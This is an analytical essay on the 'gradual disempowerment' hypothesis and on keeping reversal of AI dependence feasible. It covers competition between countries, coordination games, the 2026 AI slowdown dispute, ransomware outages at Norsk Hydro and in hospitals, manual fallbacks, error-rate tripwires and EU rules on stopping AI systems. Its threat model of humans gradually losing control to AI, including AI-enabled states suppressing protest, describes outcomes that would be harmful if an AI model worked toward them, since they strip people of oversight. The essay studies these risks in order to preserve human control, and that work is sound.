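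Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these institutions to correct the others only shifts the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and paid people who had lost their wages, those people would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes for its revenue. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government that controlled what AI systems could publish might protect people from manipulation, but it would gain power over what they heard about the government.

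### Who would give the order?

According to this argument, dependence on AI could take away people's power to order a reversal. A society might still have the skills to work without AI, and most of its members might want to, but they could have no effective way to make governments and companies comply.

A government that got most of its revenue from companies that run AI would still have the legal power to order a withdrawal, but much less reason to use it. Suppose 80% of its revenue comes from taxes on workers and their spending, and 20% from AI companies. If it ordered a withdrawal and the companies' payments stopped, it would lose a fifth of its revenue. If the shares were reversed, it would lose four-fifths, and would have to pay for hospitals and police while it waited for people to find jobs again. Voters would also have trouble forcing the government to withdraw if it no longer needed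 their work or taxes.

People could also lose influence while getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which the economy grows quickly and people live well on investments or public payments, but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. Few people would see a reason to withdraw until something went wrong.

Even so, people can hand over many decisions without permanently losing the power to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki divide permanent loss of control into steps in which people transfer authority to AI, their own influence erodes, and then they lose every realistic way of restoring it. They point out that people who have delegated much may still keep the right to decide and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Evidence that AI is taking over work supports the early steps but doesn't establish the last one.

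Even the early steps have barely begun. Only 2 per cent of American firms had made AI-related job cuts, according to the Census working paper on AI use. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but they also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### What would it cost to go first?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where citizens have the least influence. They therefore see national limits on AI as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

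The strength of this pressure would depend on how much growth a country gives up. Suppose two countries have equal economies, but one withdraws from AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other keeps AI and grows by 3 per cent. After 20 years, the second economy is about 22 per cent larger. The table also shows what happens if AI brings faster growth, and how much of its output the country without AI would have to spend on defence to match a rival that spends 2 per cent.

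| Rival's yearly growth with AI | Rival's relative size after 10 years | Rival's relative size after 20 years | Defence spending needed to match it after 20 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 1.10 times | 1.22 times | 2.4% of output |
| 5% | 1.34 times | 1.79 times | 3.6% of output |
| 12% | 2.55 times | 6.49 times | 13.0% of output |

A gap of one percentage point looks bearable. The country that withdrew would still have an economy 49 per cent larger than when it started, and it could match the other side's military budget with 2.4 per cent of its output, a share many countries already exceed. A gap of ten points would be much harder to sustain, because matching that budget would take 13 per cent, and very few countries have spent that much on defence for long in peacetime. Even the estimate for a one-point gap may be too optimistic, since equal spending wouldn't produce equal military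 strength if AI itself gave one side a large advantage.

These growth rates are invented, and AI might not raise growth permanently. If it made an economy 10 per cent larger and growth then returned to its old rate, a country that withdrew would pay the exit cost, fall 10 per cent behind its rivals and stay there. It would face much less pressure to resume using AI than if the gap widened every year.

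The country could reduce the loss by importing goods and software that other countries make with AI. But if its hospitals relied on that software, the country would still depend on AI through its suppliers, with less control over it than before.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance he would expect as people lost jobs and autonomy. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Warnings about disempowerment could also lead people to organise and prevent it.

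Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments could restrain markets and whether culture could restrain governments, and explain why they expect these checks to fail. They also mention protest, but suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict it and shut it down. The charge that nothing pushes back is therefore slightly unfair to them, but Jedlička is right that they say little about the conflict that might break out before any state had such a system.

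Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist disruptive technology, but not that they succeed. Factories kept their power looms, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs or businesses depend on it. If a government suppressed an uprising against AI, the existing order could become stronger and last for decades.

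The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, which is consistent with both accounts. A strike over AI works best while employers can't replace the strikers, so resistance and disempowerment could both happen, but at different times. Reversal depends on whether people organise while institutions still need them. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to do so than earlier ones, since many are highly skilled professionals.

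He also objects that gradual scenarios assume much the same course everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. These differences could help a society withdraw, because it could learn from the people and working methods in a country that had adopted AI slowly. But they would also preserve the competition that makes it expensive to withdraw first, and the slow adopter might itself lose business to its neighbours.

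### Would there be time to respond?

Some critics expect warning signs to appear long before people lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, argues that people will understand a slow process better as it unfolds and can respond then, perhaps with help from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly enough to leave time for adjustment.

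The adoption figures partly support this view, since only about a fifth of American firms used AI more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But some organizations move much faster than average. The Pentagon came to depend on Claude in little more than a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

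Extra time also helps only if somebody uses it to preserve skills. If the people who can work without AI retire over 30 years and nobody trains replacements, the slow pace makes the loss harder to notice.

Another objection in the notes is that people would keep their economic power by owning the companies and machines. AI could invest their money, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. This would probably give a small number of people great power. The author guesses that, if developers can make AI reliably do what people want, humanity as a whole losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

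If a few owners ruled, reversing dependence on AI might be little easier than if nobody did. The owners could order a withdrawal, but they would be the people who profited most from AI. Everyone else would also be more vulnerable than workers are now. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments or public payments has nothing to fall back on if a government takes them away.

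Formal ownership doesn't guarantee control either. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Kings fought to keep that power, though. Charles I was executed after a struggle with Parliament, and his son James II was deposed. The example supports the claim that titles can outlast power, but it also supports Jedlička's point that people who are losing power tend to fight.

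In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an online discussion of the hypothesis, one commenter asks why modern economies already support so many people who don't contribute to them. Another replies that the people who do contribute care about them. A retired miner may have a working daughter who would be furious if the government stopped his pension. That protection depends on someone in the family still having influence, so it is less reassuring if AI replaces the daughter too.

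### Could a few governments agree?

If countries withdrew from AI together, none would face the disadvantage of withdrawing alone, as with the 100 AI users in the earlier model. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about such coordination because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating.

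Suppose two rival countries agree to stop using AI. Each gets 3 units of benefit a year while both keep the agreement, and 2 if both use AI. If one secretly returns to AI, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In any single year, a country does better by cheating. But if the other country responds by returning to AI for good, the cheater gets 1 more a year than it would have under the agreement until it is discovered, and 1 less in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the other country would discover any cheating within seven years.

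The seven-year calculation assumes that the cheater's advantage ends once the other side responds. If a two-year head start gave the cheater a lasting military lead, retaliation would come too late. Inspectors might also find it easier to notice a huge new data centre than to check whether thousands of offices had resumed using AI on machines they already owned. The two countries would first have to agree on terms, even though the one ahead in AI would be giving up more.

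### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk called on the AI industry to slow down. Two days later, President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. She also describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks major legislation is unlikely before a major incident.

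Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) puts its length at 308 words. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that it was "no substitute for hard law". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and would aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Rival companies therefore agreed on some supervision, but the agreement didn't commit them to build or use less AI.

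Anthropic went further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). On those figures, Anthropic gave up about 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

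Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the news about its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This suggests that slowing down first doesn't always put a company at a competitive disadvantage, but it is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. The delay also didn't stop Anthropic from selling its existing models.

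Amodei wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He and Trump disagree about how fast to develop AI, but both fear letting a rival win. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own efforts to build superintelligence push other companies to race too.

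None of these steps took AI away from people who were using it. When Anthropic delayed a future model, the imaginary office would have handled as many cases as before, because its existing system would have kept running. OpenAI's proposal, which UA.News describes as flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, wouldn't have removed that system either.

Washington's refusal therefore suggests that a coordinated withdrawal is unlikely too. A slowdown would mostly delay future gains for developers and their investors, while a withdrawal would also take a working service from every user. Governments that won't coordinate on a slowdown are unlikely to coordinate on a withdrawal unless they have a different reason to act, which they might. Gulf states disrupted their own satellite navigation once they feared drones more than traffic jams, and a serious AI accident could lead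 Washington to reconsider too.

The same administration had shown that it could order people to stop using a popular AI system. Seven months before the companies signed their accord, it told the Pentagon to remove Claude, though it didn't ask the department to stop using AI altogether.

### What would count as evidence?

Both sides make claims that people can check over the coming years, although some of the signs would take a long time to appear.

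| What to watch | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | It falls for years as AI spreads and doesn't recover | It stays near 60 per cent, or people keep their influence after it falls |
| Strikes and protests over AI | Employers and governments carry on without making concessions | People win limits on AI that last |
| Countries that restrict AI | They fall further behind each year and abandon the limits | They bear a steady cost and keep the limits |
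| Agreements between rivals | Members cheat or leave once AI becomes more useful | Members accept inspections and continue to comply |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of output produced by AI, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of new laws. Complex laws might show that people are losing the ability to understand how AI-assisted governments rule them. But legislators have written complex laws for centuries, so researchers would need to compare countries that use a lot of AI in government with those that don't.

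The same caution applies to popular demands that fail. Even now, a majority in a democracy can't simply have a particular data centre switched off, because companies have legal rights and legislatures move slowly. A failed campaign against an AI system would support the hypothesis only if similar campaigns used to succeed, or if they failed more often where governments and employers had come to need people less.

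Labour's share of output could also fall because of trade, monopoly or tax changes, and a fall wouldn't prove that people had lost political power. The two sides differ most clearly about what would follow such a fall. If people's work had lost much of its economic value but voters could still force their government to remove an AI system it wanted to keep, the central claim of gradual disempowerment would look much weaker.

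## What keeps reversal feasible, and what does it cost?

A government can order an organisation to stop using AI, but the work will continue only if people have another way of doing it. Some evidence of what that takes comes from companies and hospitals that suddenly lost their computers, although they also lost their records and email and had no warning. Those that coped best had people who could still do the work by hand, records they could read without the lost system, and a fallback they had already used under pressure. It also helped if they could disconnect one system without stopping the others, had someone with the authority to do so, and had agreed in advance when to act.

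### Norsk Hydro's weeks on paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that the entire workforce used pen and paper for the first few days. Microsoft published this account and helped with the recovery, so the account's praise for Hydro's response deserves some caution.

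Most of Hydro's factories could keep running because their machines didn't depend directly on its office network. But they had lost their customer lists and order books, and some staff searched waste-paper baskets for printed copies. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* describes a Belgian plant that carried on almost as normal because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed every order on Monday mornings. Hydro's power stations also escaped the attack. Norwegian emergency rules required the company to keep the stations' systems separate from its main network.

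Some machines were so automated that nobody on the current staff had ever run them by hand, so retired workers came back to help. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, thinks newspapers exaggerated in crediting the retirees with saving the company, but he said that Hydro had automated some factories too much and that bringing back some manual controls made sense. Retired workers will eventually stop being a fallback, because people who spend their whole careers on automated machines will have no manual skills.

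Four of Hydro's five business areas produced close to normal amounts, although Hydro says this took a lot of extra work. Harbor Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019) puts output in the fifth, which makes shaped aluminium parts, at about 50 per cent two to three days after the attack. A week after the attack, Hydro reported 70 to 80 per cent in three of that area's four units, but the fourth, which makes building systems, was almost at a standstill. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* gives 80 to 85 per cent for the three units and 40 to 50 per cent for the fourth. By 5 April most production was back to normal or close to it, but billing and reporting were still late, according to Claims Journal (2019).

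Technicians were restoring the computers throughout, so these figures don't show how well Hydro could have worked on paper for a year. The company's documented losses exceeded 800 million kroner, roughly $90 million at the time.

### What happened to hospital patients

Hospitals also go back to paper when they lose their computers, and economists have measured some of the harm. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), attacked hospitals treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34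 to 38 per cent.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay were less certain in an earlier draft. They found an increase of either 20.7 or 36.0 per cent, depending on which hospitals they used for comparison, and the smaller figure could plausibly have been chance. Either would mean about one more death for every hundred patients. They found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which makes the total toll harder to judge. The published estimate came later and deserves more weight, but the draft shows how much the result can depend on the choice of comparison hospitals.

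In the draft, hospital deaths rose by 13 to 15 per cent among patients admitted during the first week of an attack, who fared better than those already there. A likely reason is that hospitals could send ambulances elsewhere but couldn't easily move patients in the middle of treatment. An organisation withdrawing from AI could avoid a similar problem by assigning all new cases to people while the AI finished the ones it had started.

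The attacked hospitals also relied on their neighbours, which took in nearly all the emergency patients they no longer received. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those neighbours. But *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports more ambulance arrivals and longer waits at two emergency departments during a month-long attack on other hospitals nearby. If every hospital in a region lost the same AI system at once, none would have a neighbour working normally to take its patients.

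Paper also causes mistakes, especially when staff copy information in a hurry. After a system failure at a London hospital, researchers compared the paper charts of 47 intensive-care patients with their electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, according to an abstract from the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, describes clinicians reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory.

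Records also lose their value quickly. *A resilient workforce* reports that when an attack shut down the Irish health service's computers, the backup systems held only basic patient data from the previous 7 to 15 days, which soon became irrelevant. Services that had gone entirely electronic were among the worst hit. A clerk taking over from an AI system that handles claims would need a record of what the customer had asked for, what the AI had already done and what remained to be done, rather than a copy of the AI's settings.

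Deaths during ransomware attacks are a poor estimate of the harm that giving up AI would do in hospitals. A hospital without AI would still have its scans, test results and telephones, and it could choose a quiet month to begin. The attacks are more useful for showing which preparations help, because hospitals and factories that lost the same systems had very different fallbacks.

### Testing a fallback at full load

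In November 2017, three Swedish emergency departments were without their electronic patient records for 96 hours, first for a planned update and then because the new version overloaded the servers. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) compared how long patients stayed before, during and after the failure.

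| Department | How staff tracked patients | Extra staff | Median stay normally | Median stay without records |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linköping | Digital list, with a whiteboard in reserve | A team of three | 3 h 57 min | 4 h 16 min |
| Norrköping | No replacement | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 51 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

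At Norrköping, the number of patients per bed rose from 0.71 to 1.59. Wretborn and colleagues warn that they can't prove the fallbacks caused the differences. Motala is small enough for staff to see most of the department at a glance, and Linköping had more help. Still, a whiteboard is cheap, and all three departments had known about the planned part of the shutdown for more than a month. Clinical staff had also asked for a full-scale test of the new software, but managers refused for lack of resources.

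Tests often take place when they will cause the least trouble, so they show little about how a backup would work at busy times. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched to an emergency prescription system from 2 am to 3.30 am and issued 22 prescriptions. The exercise showed that the emergency system worked, but not whether staff could keep up with it during the day.

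An insurer could learn more by having people handle one department's claims for a full working day, or preferably a week, with the AI ready to take over if urgent cases had to wait too long. Managers would count the finished claims, mistakes and delays. A week-long test would reveal problems that a one-day test would miss, such as tired staff and a growing backlog.

People also need practice between tests. Workers in the imaginary office handle 40 cases a day with AI and ten without. If they worked by hand one day in five, as in the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, each would finish 170 cases a week instead of 200, and the office would need to add nine people to its 50 to make up the difference. It could add fewer if workers practised only the skills that fade fastest, which, if the airline pilots are a guide, would be difficult judgements rather than typing.

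Fallbacks decay as manuals go out of date, trained staff leave, and managers stop scheduling drills because nothing has gone wrong. The Swedish departments may have done unusually well because their staff had just used the backup routines for the planned shutdown. A fallback that nobody has tried for five years should count as untested, even if it was once good.

### Why a second supplier isn't enough

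Hydro's factories kept working because they were only loosely connected to the network that failed. Similarly, an AI system is easier to remove if a person could take over its work without changes to the programs around it. Removal is harder if other software needs thousands of AI-generated scores a minute, or if an AI agent works across ten systems at once. A firm can test this by having a person handle a few real cases without the AI and following each one to the end.

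The fallback also has to survive whatever stops the main system. Linköping's digital list needed working computers and a local network, so a ransomware attack that took down the patient records could have disabled the list too, but not the whiteboard. Sienicki and Sienicki see a similar problem for whole societies, which may need the same institutions and infrastructure to recover from a disaster as to prevent one.

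Companies often sign up a second supplier in case their AI fails. But in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC warns that, as far as he knows, a company can't simply transfer an unfinished conversation from one model to another. The article advises companies to test any fallback in advance.

A second AI supplier protects a firm if one supplier fails, but not if every AI system becomes unusable, for example because of a new law or the discovery of a serious flaw common to all of them. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year, independently of the others, and there is a 2 per cent chance of an event that makes every system unusable. A firm with one supplier then has about a 12 per cent chance of losing AI during the year. A second supplier cuts this to about 3 per cent, but no number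 of suppliers can bring it below 2 per cent.

Extra suppliers might even make the remaining losses worse. If staff always have another model to switch to, they will almost never work without AI, and managers will see little reason to pay for a manual fallback. The firm would be safer from ordinary outages but less able to cope with a rare event that ended all its use of AI.

### Who may stop it, and when?

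Hydro's IT department had already shut down the network when the company's head of information security got the call at 4 am, although nobody yet fully understood the attack. The early shutdown limited the damage, and it was possible because the people on duty could act before the executives met. Hospital clinicians in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, by contrast, recalled chaotic moves to paper at night, without clear leadership or an agreed procedure. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of Austrian laboratories, calls for someone to be explicitly responsible for deciding whether to continue, and for a check afterwards that paper and electronic records agree.

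Authority to stop using an AI system may not be enough when the system is only suspected of doing harm, as in the ambulance dispatch example. If people agree in advance on what would trigger a reversal, they can weigh these harms before an emergency, when they have time to argue and no particular decision to defend.

Suppose an insurer's staff decide 200 randomly chosen claims by hand each week, without seeing the AI's answers, and compare their decisions with the AI's. The AI normally gets 2 per cent wrong, or about four of the 200. The insurer agrees to suspend the AI if it gets ten or more wrong in one week. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the AI's error rate tripled to 6 per cent, the check would have about a three-in-four chance of catching the change in any one week.

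A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms, each of which would slow the insurer's work for a while. Some dangers, such as a rare but disastrous mistake, wouldn't show up in a sample of 200. The weekly check also gives staff some practice. The limit does little if managers can raise it whenever the AI is about to reach it, so someone who isn't responsible for the department's output should have to approve any change.

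After stopping an AI agent, staff may also have to undo some of what it did. Yu told ITPro that the hard part is reversing an agent's mistakes without also reversing its legitimate actions from the same period. Staff can separate the two only if they have a record of each action that they can follow without the agent's help.

### What is a fallback worth?

A fallback is worth the yearly chance of needing it times the loss it would avoid:

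yearly value = p × (loss without the fallback − loss with it).

If the chance of losing the AI in a given year is 5 per cent, and the loss would cost 60 million without a fallback and 10 million with one, the fallback is worth 0.05 × 50 million, or 2.5 million a year. An organisation that cares only about its average costs should keep the fallback if it costs less than that to maintain. If neglect meant that the fallback saved only 20 million in an emergency, its value would fall to 1 million a year, even though the organisation might still be paying most of the original cost.

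The estimate of p, the yearly chance that an organisation will need its fallback, is usually a guess, and experience corrects it slowly. If p is 5 per cent, an organisation has a 36 per cent chance of going 20 years without needing the fallback. A manager who abolished the fallback would save money every year and might well retire before anyone knew whether the decision was wise.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to pay more than the formula suggests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, keeping it for now has an extra benefit, because they can still choose either course once they know more. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Later writers call this benefit "option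 value", or more precisely "quasi-option value".

Suppose the fallback costs 3 million a year, half a million more than it is worth on average. The chance of needing it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent, and the organisation will know which after a year's experience. At 1 per cent, the fallback is worth only 0.5 million a year, so the organisation should drop it. At 9 per cent, it is worth 4.5 million, which is 1.5 million more than it costs.

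Keeping the fallback for the first year therefore loses 0.5 million on average, but gives an even chance of gaining 1.5 million a year for the next nine years. Ignoring interest, the organisation gains 6.25 million on average over the ten years. If it dismissed the trained staff at once and could never replace them, it would gain nothing. Even if it could rebuild the team for 5 million, it would do 2 million worse on average than if it had kept the staff for the first year.

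Dixit's reasoning about delaying an expensive exit also gives a firm that has just adopted AI a reason to keep its manual team for a while. Keeping the team has this extra value only if the firm learns something useful in the meantime and acts on it. A company that keeps the team for a year without testing the AI or measuring its errors has paid to be able to return to manual work, but can't judge well whether it should.

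These sums also leave out losses to others. When attacked hospitals diverted their ambulances, neighbouring hospitals had to find beds and staff for the patients. Companies tend to spend too little on fallbacks if customers or the public would bear much of the harm, which is a standard argument for requiring fallbacks by law.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. Article 14 covers AI systems with "high-risk" uses, which include choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and dispatching emergency services. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

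These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

An ambulance service could comply with Article 14 and still be unable to manage without AI, because the article requires that somebody be able to stop the system but not that there be enough trained dispatchers to take over. Most office uses, such as summarising reports or writing software, fall outside the high-risk rules unless they are part of a listed use.

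Financial firms have a stricter duty under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and others must have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions, so that they can leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming service to clients. They must also document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. An AI service that decides insurance claims could well fall under these rules.

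But the act lets a firm plan to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, possibly by running an AI model on its own computers. Either plan would satisfy a rule about dependence on suppliers but leave the firm just as dependent on AI. The Pentagon's removal of Claude would have been a fairly successful exit by this standard. Regulators could close this gap by asking firms to show, for a few essential functions, how much they could do without any AI and for how long.

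The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework advises organisations to assign responsibility for replacing, disengaging or deactivating AI systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and to plan for retiring systems safely. It also recommends considering workable alternatives that don't use AI, which neither European law clearly requires. But the framework is voluntary, and it sets no minimum volume of work that the alternative must be able to handle.

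### When there is too much work to do by hand

A manual fallback has to cover only the work that can't wait, for long enough to hire people, install simpler software or reduce the demand. The hardest objection to a fallback is that people can't do as much work as AI does, and no company will keep 150 idle clerks in case its software fails. But the fallback doesn't have to replace the AI's full output on the first day.

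Straw and colleagues describe how a cancer service rationed infusions, such as chemotherapy, during a cyberattack. Infusion visits initially fell by 63 per cent. Staff used a tiered system that set priority by how close a patient was to organ damage and whether their pain was getting worse. Patients lower on the list still faced delays that could harm them, but staff didn't have to invent a rule for each person.

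Rationing requires a way to identify the urgent cases. An insurer that can handle a quarter of its claims by hand may cope for some weeks if fewer than a quarter are urgent. But if the AI also sorts the claims, losing it would leave staff without a way to find the urgent ones. A short form on which customers state their deadline, or a simple rule based on the type of claim, could be enough, but the insurer would have to set it up beforehand.

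For some work, it is unrealistic for people to do even a small share by hand. A large card network screens so many payments for fraud every second that people couldn't check a useful fraction of them. Without AI, the network could fall back on older software with fixed rules, set lower spending limits or accept more fraud for a time. If none of these options were tolerable, it could switch to a different AI system but couldn't stop using AI.

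Before expanding a service with AI, an organisation can work out how much of it could continue without AI. Suppose a benefits office can process 5,000 urgent applications a week without AI and now receives 4,000. If AI would let it promise same-week decisions to another 10,000 people, the office could pay for more capacity that doesn't depend on AI, limit the promise to 1,000 of them, or accept that it couldn't keep the promise without AI. Limiting the promise at that point is much easier than withdrawing it after 10,000 people have come to rely on it.
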